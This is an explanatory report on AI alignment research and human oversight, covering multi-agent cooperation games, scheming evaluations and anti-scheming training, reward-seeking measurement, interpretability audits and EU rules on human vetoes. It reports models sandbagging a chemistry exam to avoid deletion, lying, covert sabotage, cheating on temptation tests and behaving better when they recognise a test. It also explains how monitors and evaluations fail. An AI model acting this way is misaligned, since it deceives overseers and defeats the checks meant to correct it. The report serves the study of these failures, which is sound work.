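| Model | Score as a share of the program's | Software asks, model decides whether to share | Software shares, model asks and submits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
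| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 was clearly able to play the game well, since it scored 95% when software did the sharing. When it only had to answer requests, it withheld information that it could have sent at no loss to itself. Across the study's eight models, general capability had almost no correlation with the score (*r* = 0.16), but eight models are too few to rule out even a fairly strong relationship. A small payment for sharing helped the models that withheld information. The result has limited relevance to Greenblatt's argument, because he assumes an AI that obeys and o3 disobeyed its instructions. It is better evidence that alignment was unsolved in these models than that aligned agents would fail to cooperate.

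Other games give each agent a reason to be selfish. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a fishing game in which agents decide how much to catch from a common stock and then talk. The game lasts up to 12 months but ends early if the stock collapses. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports a similar game. When all agents had equal power, groups made up entirely of DeepSeek-V3.2 or entirely of Mistral-Large-3 preserved the resource for all 12 rounds in each of five runs. When one agent became a "King" with more power than the rest, only one of five models, Gemini-3.1-Flash, kept cooperating fully. When the King could also misreport the state of the resource, only DeepSeek-V3.2 still survived to any substantial degree. Real negotiations between citizens, companies and states would look more like the unequal versions.

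Some results support Duvenaud's worry directly. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason often became free-riders in a public goods game, in which everyone benefits from a shared pot whether or not they pay into it. The closest match to his arms race is in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which found that frontier models adopt extreme policies in simplified races to develop AI, while people's choices vary more.

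In Johnson (2026), *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource that could serve between one and six of them. More sophisticated groups, with varied models that learned from experience, overloaded it more often when it could serve fewer than about half of the agents, and less often when it could serve more. When it could serve only one, the agents overloaded it 91.5% of the time, while the most successful type of agent won 84% of its rounds.

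This is weak evidence about AI diplomats because Johnson used tiny models that could not talk to each other, and he set the simplest group to try for access at exactly the rate that made average demand equal capacity. But he also cites a test of larger commercial models in which the more capable ones did worse. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) also reports that "stronger" models can worsen collective outcomes when resources are short.

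Bargaining experiments are somewhat more encouraging. In Liang and Xu's *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a buyer and a seller negotiated the quantity of a product and the payment for it, and only the buyer knew the demand. More capable models created more total value. The split depended mostly on how patient the prompt told each agent to be, which accounted for 90% of the explained variation. An owner can change that setting for free, so owners might all choose very patient agents and wait longer for every deal.

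Capable models can lack some bargaining skills. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that agents could accurately work out what the other side wanted but did not reliably get better deals as a result. Opening offers largely determined the final deal. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models tended to concede more when they were in the stronger position. But bigger models can still take advantage of smaller ones. Larger Qwen models got better deals as both buyers and sellers in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which supports Kulveit's fear that a company's AI would outbargain a citizen's cheaper one.

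### Results that would move each side

None of these experiments isolates what Duvenaud asks about. To do that, researchers would need to give each agent a different owner to be loyal to, with conflicting interests among the owners, and then make all the agents more capable together while keeping the rest of the game the same. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that competent agents can serve their owners rationally and still produce a poor result for everyone, so loyalty alone doesn't guarantee a good outcome. If more capable agents reached agreement faster and kept their promises more often, including when some were much more capable than others, Duvenaud would have good reason to move towards Greenblatt's view. If they deadlocked more often, that would support Duvenaud's present view.

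Greenblatt could accept a lot of deadlock, because his argument needs only some people to stay in power. The argument would be harder to defend if, in a simulation, honest advisers warned every owner and control still passed to the companies' AIs, or if real boards understood such a warning and gave up their authority anyway. He would also have to reconsider if the cost of making a model safe and proving that it is stayed high from one generation to the next. Davidson's instability argument would be weaker if several generations of AI-led alignment research left the rate of faults unchanged with no sign of sabotage.

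Byrnes's doubt is the easiest to test now. Researchers could give a few hundred people saving for retirement an AI adviser that is honest about unwelcome long-term risks, and let them switch at any time to one that tells them what they want to hear. If most people kept the honest adviser and acted on its warnings, Greenblatt's first three steps would look considerably safer.

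## Can tests and interpretability find hidden aims?

Greenblatt and Davidson both rely on AI giving people honest advice. Before anyone acts on that advice, someone has to find out whether the AI has hidden aims. Developers can watch what a model does in tests, read its written reasoning and examine its internal activity. All of these methods have exposed behaviour that developers didn't intend, but they are much worse at showing that a model has no hidden aims.

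### How researchers build and score a scheming evaluation

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 took a chemistry exam containing a hidden note stating that developers would delete any model that scored well. The model worked out the correct answers but deliberately failed, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS. The exam had the four things an evaluation for scheming needs: a task, a reason to deceive, an opportunity to do so, and an action that researchers could record.

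Marius Hobbhahn's talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* explains how Apollo builds such tests. Most of the scenarios take a model five to ten steps. Many include a rule that the model must break to complete its task, so an honest model has to report that it can't finish. Apollo counts a "covert action" when the model hides what it did, strategically leaves out something important, or lies. The model's reason may come from its instructions, something it reads during the task, or its own preferences.

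Covert actions are a proxy for scheming. Hobbhahn worries about future models that pursue a coherent goal across situations, and he says current models don't really do this. A low rate of covert actions is therefore good evidence about short deceptions but only indirect evidence about a model with a long plan.

Each scenario has a yes-or-no outcome that researchers can determine from the model's actions. But a model can also break a rule because it is confused. For a study with OpenAI in September 2025, about six people spent several full days reading the reasoning behind every flagged action and counted only cases where the model plainly intended to deceive. Hobbhahn estimates that a looser standard would roughly double the rates.

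Another kind of test measures whether a model could scheme if it tried. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) describe five tests of a model's ability to get around oversight and eleven of how well it understands its own circumstances. They argue that a model that fails these tests almost certainly can't cause severe harm by scheming. None of the models they tested reached a worrying level. This argument is stronger than one based on good behaviour because it doesn't depend on the model's aims. But it holds only if the model doesn't fail on purpose, as o3 did in its chemistry exam, and developers have since replaced the tested models with more capable ones.

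### Training models not to deceive

The September 2025 study tried to train covert behaviour out of o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. The researchers used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason from written rules. Their rules took up a page at most and told the model not to lie or deceive, and what to do when its goals conflicted. The training had four steps:

1. The model worked through simple scenarios with the rules in its prompt.
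2. The researchers kept the answers in which it reasoned about the rules and took no covert action.
3. They trained the model on these answers with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it would learn to recall them.
4. They used reinforcement learning to reward honest actions, without scoring the reasoning.

A model could earn full reward in such training by refusing every task. The researchers therefore added nearly identical scenarios that had an honest solution, and rewarded the model for finding it.

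The researchers then tested the models in 26 more varied environments, covering sabotage, misreporting and deliberate underperformance. The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. In the remaining cases, the models sometimes ignored the rules and sometimes cited them but lied anyway. Occasionally, a model invented a rule that required it to lie.

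The improvement mostly survived further training. After coding practice that used more than 100 times as much compute as the anti-scheming training, the rate of covert actions rose only from 0.3% to 0.8%. The researchers also gave o4-mini a secret goal of sabotaging another model, GPT-5, before they applied the anti-scheming training. Afterwards it attempted sabotage much less often and was more open about it. In some runs it announced the sabotage in advance and then emailed people about it. The researchers still found some covert sabotage, though.

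The models may have learned to recognise tests of honesty rather than to be honest. Before training, o3 wrote in about 2% of cases that it was probably being tested for something like honesty. After training, both models did so in about 5%. To test whether these remarks affected behaviour, the researchers deleted them from the models' reasoning and let the models continue. Covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. Inserting such remarks into reasoning that had none reduced covert actions from 24% to 18%.

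The models behaved better when they thought they were in a test. But inserting that thought removed only a quarter of the covert actions, while training had removed about 97%. These numbers support Hobbhahn's view that recognizing tests very likely can't explain the whole improvement, although they don't account for any recognition that the models didn't write down.

Ordinary training seems to be a bigger source of test recognition. In an internal OpenAI model without any safety training, the rate at which the model wrote that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during a large reinforcement learning run. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025, recognised Apollo's tests in 54% of cases on the strictest measure and 80% on the next strictest. Hobbhahn said he could no longer trust the numbers for that model. More realistic tests would help for a while, but he expects each new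 set to stop working as models improve.

### Models that aim to please the grader

A model can behave well in training because it is doing what its developers intend, or because it has worked out what earns a high score. As long as both lead to the same behaviour, nobody can tell from that behaviour which explanation is right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish them. It calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its output.

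The method changes a model's beliefs and records its subsequent behaviour. It trains two copies of one model, each on roughly 9,000 invented articles, memos and transcripts. The first copy's documents describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users who prefer ordinary loops. The second copy's documents describe the reverse. If the first copy then writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap in the grader's favour is 30 percentage points.

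The articles have to describe a grader whose preferences conflict with someone else's. In early trials without that conflict, models inferred that whatever one authority liked, the others probably liked too, so a model that followed the grader's preference could have been trying to serve its users. The researchers also did not state the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

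To check the method, they trained three models to please a known authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps identified the correct authority every time. They also applied the method to a model that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward. Its gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

They then examined versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions followed the grader more, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. In the most informative test, a model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't complete its task without that tool. The table shows how often two versions broke the promise.

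| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The second column shows that the model's honesty depended on what it believed would score well. An evaluator who saw only the third column would miss this and conclude that training had made the model more honest. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports the same pattern in a test where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports.

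These versions of o3 never had the safety training that a released model gets, and the invented documents may have made honesty more prominent in general, so the exact rates wouldn't apply to a released model. A reward-seeker also isn't necessarily a schemer. Its only aim may be a good score, in which case, as Davidson points out, it would have no reason to seek power in the wider world. Or it may seek good scores to avoid retraining, so that it can pursue another aim later. The measurement can't distinguish these motives, and both kinds of model would do well in a scheming evaluation.

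### Why such traits spread during training

Reinforcement learning makes whatever led to reward more common, including habits nobody meant to reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the general argument by tracing what causes a pattern of thought to gain influence over a model's behaviour. Two groups of researchers have since quantified this argument.

Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20% of its attempts at a task. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others 50%, so in every 100 attempts, 12 of the 52 successes involve thinking about the grader. If a round of training makes each kind of attempt as common as it was among the successes, the habit's share rises from 20% to 23%. After ten such rounds it reaches 61%, even though the success rates never changed and nobody rewarded the habit itself.

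*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this idea with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology in which selection changes the average level of a trait according to its covariance with success. In a toy simulation, the researchers rewarded only the quality of an action and varied an unrelated trait's correlation with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, and the equation closely matched both curves. A trait that never appeared in the model's attempts couldn't spread, however useful it would have been.

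Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced a broader framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). They want to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can remove the cause of a misaligned trait instead of training against its symptoms.

One such pressure may be variety in the training tasks, which could favour habits that are useful in many of them, such as seeking reward. If a developer divides 1,000 rounds of training equally among 10 kinds of task, the model gets 100 rounds to learn the particular skills for each. With 500 kinds of task, it gets only two. But the habit of working out what the grader rewards gets 1,000 rounds of practice either way, provided that it carries over from one task to another. Developers can't easily avoid this by training on fewer kinds of task, since variety is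 also a large part of what makes a model useful.

Hobbhahn makes a related argument that training can teach a model to scheme. If cheating is the best way to complete a training task, and another grader penalises visible lies, then enough training will teach the model to cheat in ways that grader doesn't check. He would like to be able to predict this result by inspecting the training environment, but thinks researchers are very far from that. A developer who could predict it would depend less on catching the deception afterwards.

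### How far to trust written reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they act, which can reveal a lot. In one case that Højmark and colleagues cite from Anthropic's records, a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers to a task and submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An investigator who saw only the final answer would probably have missed this.

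But most chains of thought are harder to interpret. Hobbhahn's group had access to o3's full reasoning for about six months. The reasoning mixed normal English with strings of words such as "disclaim", "vantage" and "overshadow", and nobody fully understood what these meant in context. One transcript was about as long as *Macbeth*. The model might consider deceiving someone, speculate about its grader, turn to something unrelated and then act, with no clear link between the reasoning and the action.

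Models also act on thoughts they don't write down. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so at least 7% of transcripts contained such actions without any mention of the grader. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes even though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) accordingly treats written test awareness as a lower bound on actual awareness.

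Developers could make the problem worse by penalizing a model for writing about deception, because it may learn to stop writing about deception but still deceive. The anti-scheming study therefore rewarded only actions during reinforcement learning. At an earlier stage, though, the researchers had chosen training answers that showed good reasoning, and Hobbhahn acknowledges that this put some pressure on what the models wrote.

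Written reasoning is therefore much better evidence that a model is deceptive than that it is honest. If a model writes that it will lie and then lies, there is little doubt that the lie was deliberate, but a model that writes nothing suspicious may be honest or may have decided to lie without putting the decision into words.

### Looking for aims inside a model

Interpretability could in principle find an aim that a model neither acts on nor writes about. The simplest tool is a linear probe. As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a direction in the space of activations that separates one kind of text from another.

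Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built one to detect whether a model treats a prompt as a test. They took 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues (2025). The prompts in each pair differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. With *a*(*x*) for the activations at the end of prompt *x*, they computed

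*v* = average over the pairs of [*a*(real user) − *a*(evaluator)].

They scored each new prompt by measuring how far its activations lay along *v*. A low score meant the model represented the prompt as a test.

The researchers tried this on six open-weight models. In the best layer of each, the probe achieved an AUROC above 0.7, meaning it would rank a random test prompt and a random real one correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of the models' answers contained no sign of test awareness, and the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test (the correlation stayed below 0.19). When the researchers shifted the activations of four of the models in the "test" direction, those models mentioned tests more often. The direction therefore has some influence on what a model writes, but the internal signal and the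 written one are far from interchangeable.

A probe detects only what researchers thought to look for, and detecting that a model knows it is being tested doesn't reveal its aims. Feature dictionaries are meant to help find aims that researchers didn't think to look for. A program called a sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into thousands or millions of "features", of which only a few are active at any moment. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature and try to label it. They might find a feature for flattering the grader even if nobody had suspected the model of doing so.

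Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes how much sparse autoencoders add. He argues that most neurons already have one main function, and that sparse autoencoders mostly recover those same neurons. He audited one Qwen model and found that about 90% of its neurons fit this description, according to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026). If he is right, researchers could read a network more directly than they had assumed. Africa calls the idea a working hypothesis and considers its most optimistic version highly speculative.

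Blind audits test whether such tools can find a hidden aim. One group gives a model the aim, and other groups try to discover it. In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the quirks of the automated scorers that developers use in training, and to conceal this. Three of four teams worked out the aim. They had access to the model's weights and training data, and their methods included feature dictionaries, searches of the data and long conversations with the model. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the aim.

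This was a real success, but the conditions were favourable because the researchers had planted a single aim and the auditors knew there was something to find. In a later exercise, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the auditors couldn't reliably tell which models were underperforming on purpose and which were simply weak. The fourth team's failure also matters for institutions that rent their AI from a supplier. A grants agency, for example, can talk to the model but can't inspect its weights or training data, so it must rely on the supplier's audit or on an outside auditor with better access.

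### Audits of the newest models

Anthropic now uses interpretability in its audits of models it sells. Its newest model is Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026 alongside Fable 5.2, a version with stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In the audit, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for signs of various internal states. A score of 6 or more means the state is connected to a concrete choice the model made.

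*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 for test awareness in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32%, 35% and 36% for three earlier models. Recognising the test seems to have affected what the model did in those transcripts, but cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how. The model might have been more honest than usual, more cautious, or different in some harmless way, and these possibilities have very different implications for its good results.

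An outside experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), suggests that some of Fable 5.2's apparent honesty depends on recognising certain kinds of test. In a test environment that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Across a set of such temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as the next most honest model. But it also cheated on an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws, which hadn't been designed as a temptation. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

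Anthropic's assessment became slightly less confident during 2026. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that severe misalignment that is pervasive and unknown to the company is very unlikely. The argument rests on experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to create misaligned ones, the training process and the audit results. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the rating at low.

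Audits can't rule out a hidden aim, so developers also rely on AI control, the restrictions and monitoring meant to limit what a disloyal model can do. But a long period without incidents under these restrictions doesn't prove that a model is loyal, because a disloyal model waiting for a better opportunity would also cause no incidents.

### What a passed test is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a developer should learn from a pass. Suppose that, before testing, the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming. The test catches 60% of schemers and wrongly flags 2% of honest models. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be schemers, and 40 of them would pass. Of the 900 honest models, 882 would pass. The probability that a model is scheming if it passes is therefore

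40 / (40 + 882) ≈ 4.3%.

That is a useful result, since the test has cut the risk by more than half. Now suppose that the model recognises tests and the detection rate falls to 10%. Of the 100 schemers, 90 pass, and the probability after a pass is

90 / (90 + 882) ≈ 9.3%.

The developer has learned almost nothing, even though the test and the model's result look exactly the same as before. A failed test is still informative in both cases:

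| Share of schemers that the test catches | Probability of scheming after a pass | Probability of scheming after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.3% | 77% |
| 10% | 9.3% | 36% |

More tests help only if a schemer that passes one might fail the next. If each test catches 60% of schemers and the tests are independent, a second pass would lower the probability that the model is a schemer to 1.8%, and a third to about 0.8%. But suppose 40% of schemers recognise every test and the other 60% recognise none and always fail. A single test would still catch 60% of schemers, but the probability would remain at 4% or slightly more however many tests the model passed. A large collection of similar tests may therefore be little more useful than one. A developer would gain more from combining methods that fail for different reasons, such as a behavioural test and an examination of the model's internals.

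The detection rate is the least certain number in the calculation. Nobody has a collection of confirmed schemers to measure it on, so researchers have to use models in which they planted an aim themselves. These may be easier to catch than a model that acquired its aim and learned to recognise tests during training. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) showed that AI agents can already find training methods that improve benchmark scores for deception and nine other faults. But a better score is good news only if the benchmark still detects what it is meant to detect.

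Passing even a perfect test for hidden aims does not make structural disempowerment less likely. Suppose the managers of a grants agency think there is a 30% chance that their officials will stop reading the files within ten years. They test the agency's AI with a method that catches every schemer and never flags an honest model, and the AI passes. An honest AI would have passed whether or not the officials were going to stop reading, so the chance that they will is still 30%. If the managers respond by letting the AI decide more cases alone, the chance goes up.

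## Can people keep a working veto over AI decisions?

Even a grants agency whose AI passed every test would need rules about what its officials must decide for themselves. A delegation limit keeps AI out of a decision altogether. Prior approval lets an AI propose a decision, but a named person must agree before it takes effect. Later reversal lets the AI's decision take effect at once and gives somebody the power to undo it.

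Each of these safeguards requires something different of the person in charge, so they are not strict, moderate and lenient versions of the same one.

| Rule | Time | Knowledge | Authority | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation limit | Enough to work through every case from the start | Full competence in the work | Power to decide, which managers can't pass to an AI to save money | Sources of information other than the AI |
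| Prior approval | Enough to check each proposal before the deadline | Enough to spot a bad proposal, including what it leaves out | Power to refuse without a penalty for the delay | Another way to get the work done after a refusal |
| Later reversal | Enough to find the error before the harm becomes permanent | Enough to trace a harm back to the decision that caused it | Power to undo the decision and compensate people | An earlier state to which people can return |

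A veto is hard to use when there is no workable alternative to the AI's decision. A hospital manager may have full authority to reject an AI's plan for tomorrow's operations, but will accept it if nobody else can draw up a plan by morning. Reversing a decision afterward may not undo all the harm. A tax office can refund a wrong bill, but it can't easily return the house that a family sold to pay it.

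*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual terms for a person's role in overseeing an AI system. Someone *in the loop* approves each decision, someone *on the loop* monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, and someone *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews overall performance. A person over the loop cannot veto individual decisions, although an organisation may still call this human oversight.

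### What European law requires

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, as a loan refusal does. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still give their side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. The article therefore combines a form of prior approval with a right to seek reversal.

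The GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers only those based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank can argue that it doesn't apply if a clerk confirms each loan refusal. European data protection authorities answer that the clerk's involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the clerk must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice also ruled, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Courts may therefore have to work out how much a person contributed to a decision, which a signature alone doesn't show.

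The European Commission has proposed rewriting the article as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. Under the proposal, a company could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even where a person could have made the same decision. Member states seem to have resisted, as EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council appeared to drop the change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council agreed its position in October 2026, but negotiations on a final law can't start until the European Parliament has agreed its own.

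Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act covers knowledge and authority fairly well, but it sets no minimum time for reviewing each case, and it doesn't require organisations to keep people who could do the work if an overseer stopped the system.

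These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Council adopted a postponement on 29 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*), and it took effect on 27 July. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Many organisations will therefore settle into habits of checking, or not checking, AI decisions before the duties apply.

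### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

Nobody can reverse a missile strike, so the debate about military AI is about what a person must do beforehand. On 21 November 2026, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, agreed in Geneva to spend two years developing rules for weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no human oversight. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, and the agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. According to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), seven countries had proposed negotiating a rulebook, but the conference promised only to "elaborate" a possible accord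 by 2028.

Compliance with even a binding rule would be hard to verify. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz recall a treaty that banned one Russian missile but not another that looked identical from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. With AI, inspectors have nothing comparable to measure. Whether a drone waits for its operator's approval may depend on one software setting, which a government could change an hour after the inspectors left.

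The rules will also have to define human control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives two conditions: the system's behaviour must respond to a person's reasons, and investigators must be able to trace that behaviour to someone who understood the system and could influence it. If an operator had only five seconds to approve each target, the system would probably fail the second condition, even if the log recorded a human approval for every strike.

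### How well people check AI advice

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are unable to perform the oversight they call for. He thought such policies could do harm by making flawed algorithms look legitimate and shifting blame from the agency to the employee who approved the output. He proposed instead that an agency be required to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that its proposed form of oversight works before it could seek democratic approval.

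Experiments mostly support his doubts about people's ability to catch errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
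|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group misjudged more than half the cases. A hospital would probably notice a product that failed this often, so the study is better evidence of how people respond to an adviser they trust than of how many errors to expect in a clinic.

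Training in AI doesn't seem to be enough to protect people from wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could consult GPT-4o, now an old model, on six invented cases. About 70% did. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice given to one group, and that group did significantly worse than the group given error-free advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

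That gap partly reflects the good advice the first group received, so it doesn't measure harm alone. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, which *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites, comes closer to isolating the harm. Correct advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice pushed their accuracy below what they had managed unaided.

People leave some AI mistakes uncorrected partly because correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and also when they viewed AI favourably. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be harder to catch because a reviewer who has just read 500 good drafts has little reason to expect a bad one.

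However, not every study finds automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Several of the nine had paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks, such as guessing whether a stranger would reoffend. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did work from their own jobs, and all four studies that didn't find it had tested such experts. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers couldn't distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who had none. The physicians don't seem to have copied the chatbot, but we can't tell from this what they would have done with a bad assessment.

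People can also trust an AI too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those who could use a language model scored 76% and the others scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. A veto over an AI that is usually right can therefore make decisions worse. An organisation that counts overrulings as proof that oversight is working may only be rewarding people for rejecting good advice.

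### A company that doubled its output

Most of these experiments were short and used invented cases, but *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company for 28 months. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer within a year. Developers typically submit each change as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of them to AI.

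The number of changes grew 3.1-fold, because the company also had more developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Applying the study's percentages to every 100 changes at the start gives roughly these numbers:

| Changes | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19 | 260 |
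| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more code than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month while approving about twice as many without comment.

Despite this, the share of changes that reverted (undid) earlier ones fell slightly. That could mean the company had delegated sensibly. Perhaps much of the old reviewing was a formality, and AI reviewers caught what the departed human reviewers would have. He and colleagues also found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. And AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size, so reviewers hadn't simply stopped paying attention to them.

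But developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem. Suppose 2% of changes are faulty and developers notice and revert half of them, or 1% of all changes. If the faulty share doubles to 4% and developers notice only a quarter of the faulty changes, they still revert 1% of all changes, but the share they miss triples from 1% to 3%. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts don't capture all defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain, and they treat their result only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

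The first ten months plausibly reflect sound delegation of routine work, because a lot of bad code would probably have broken things that customers noticed. But the figures provide almost no evidence about sabotage, because a well-made back door breaks nothing and gives nobody a reason to revert it. The company could learn much more from planted faults, like those in the grants agency's test drafts.

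### Fifty-eight seconds for each decision

Suppose a benefits office's AI makes 10,000 decisions a day, and 20 reviewers working eight-hour days must approve every one. They would have about 58 seconds for each decision, which is enough to read a summary, probably one that the AI wrote, but not the file. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research that found people are most likely to skip independent checks under this kind of time pressure.

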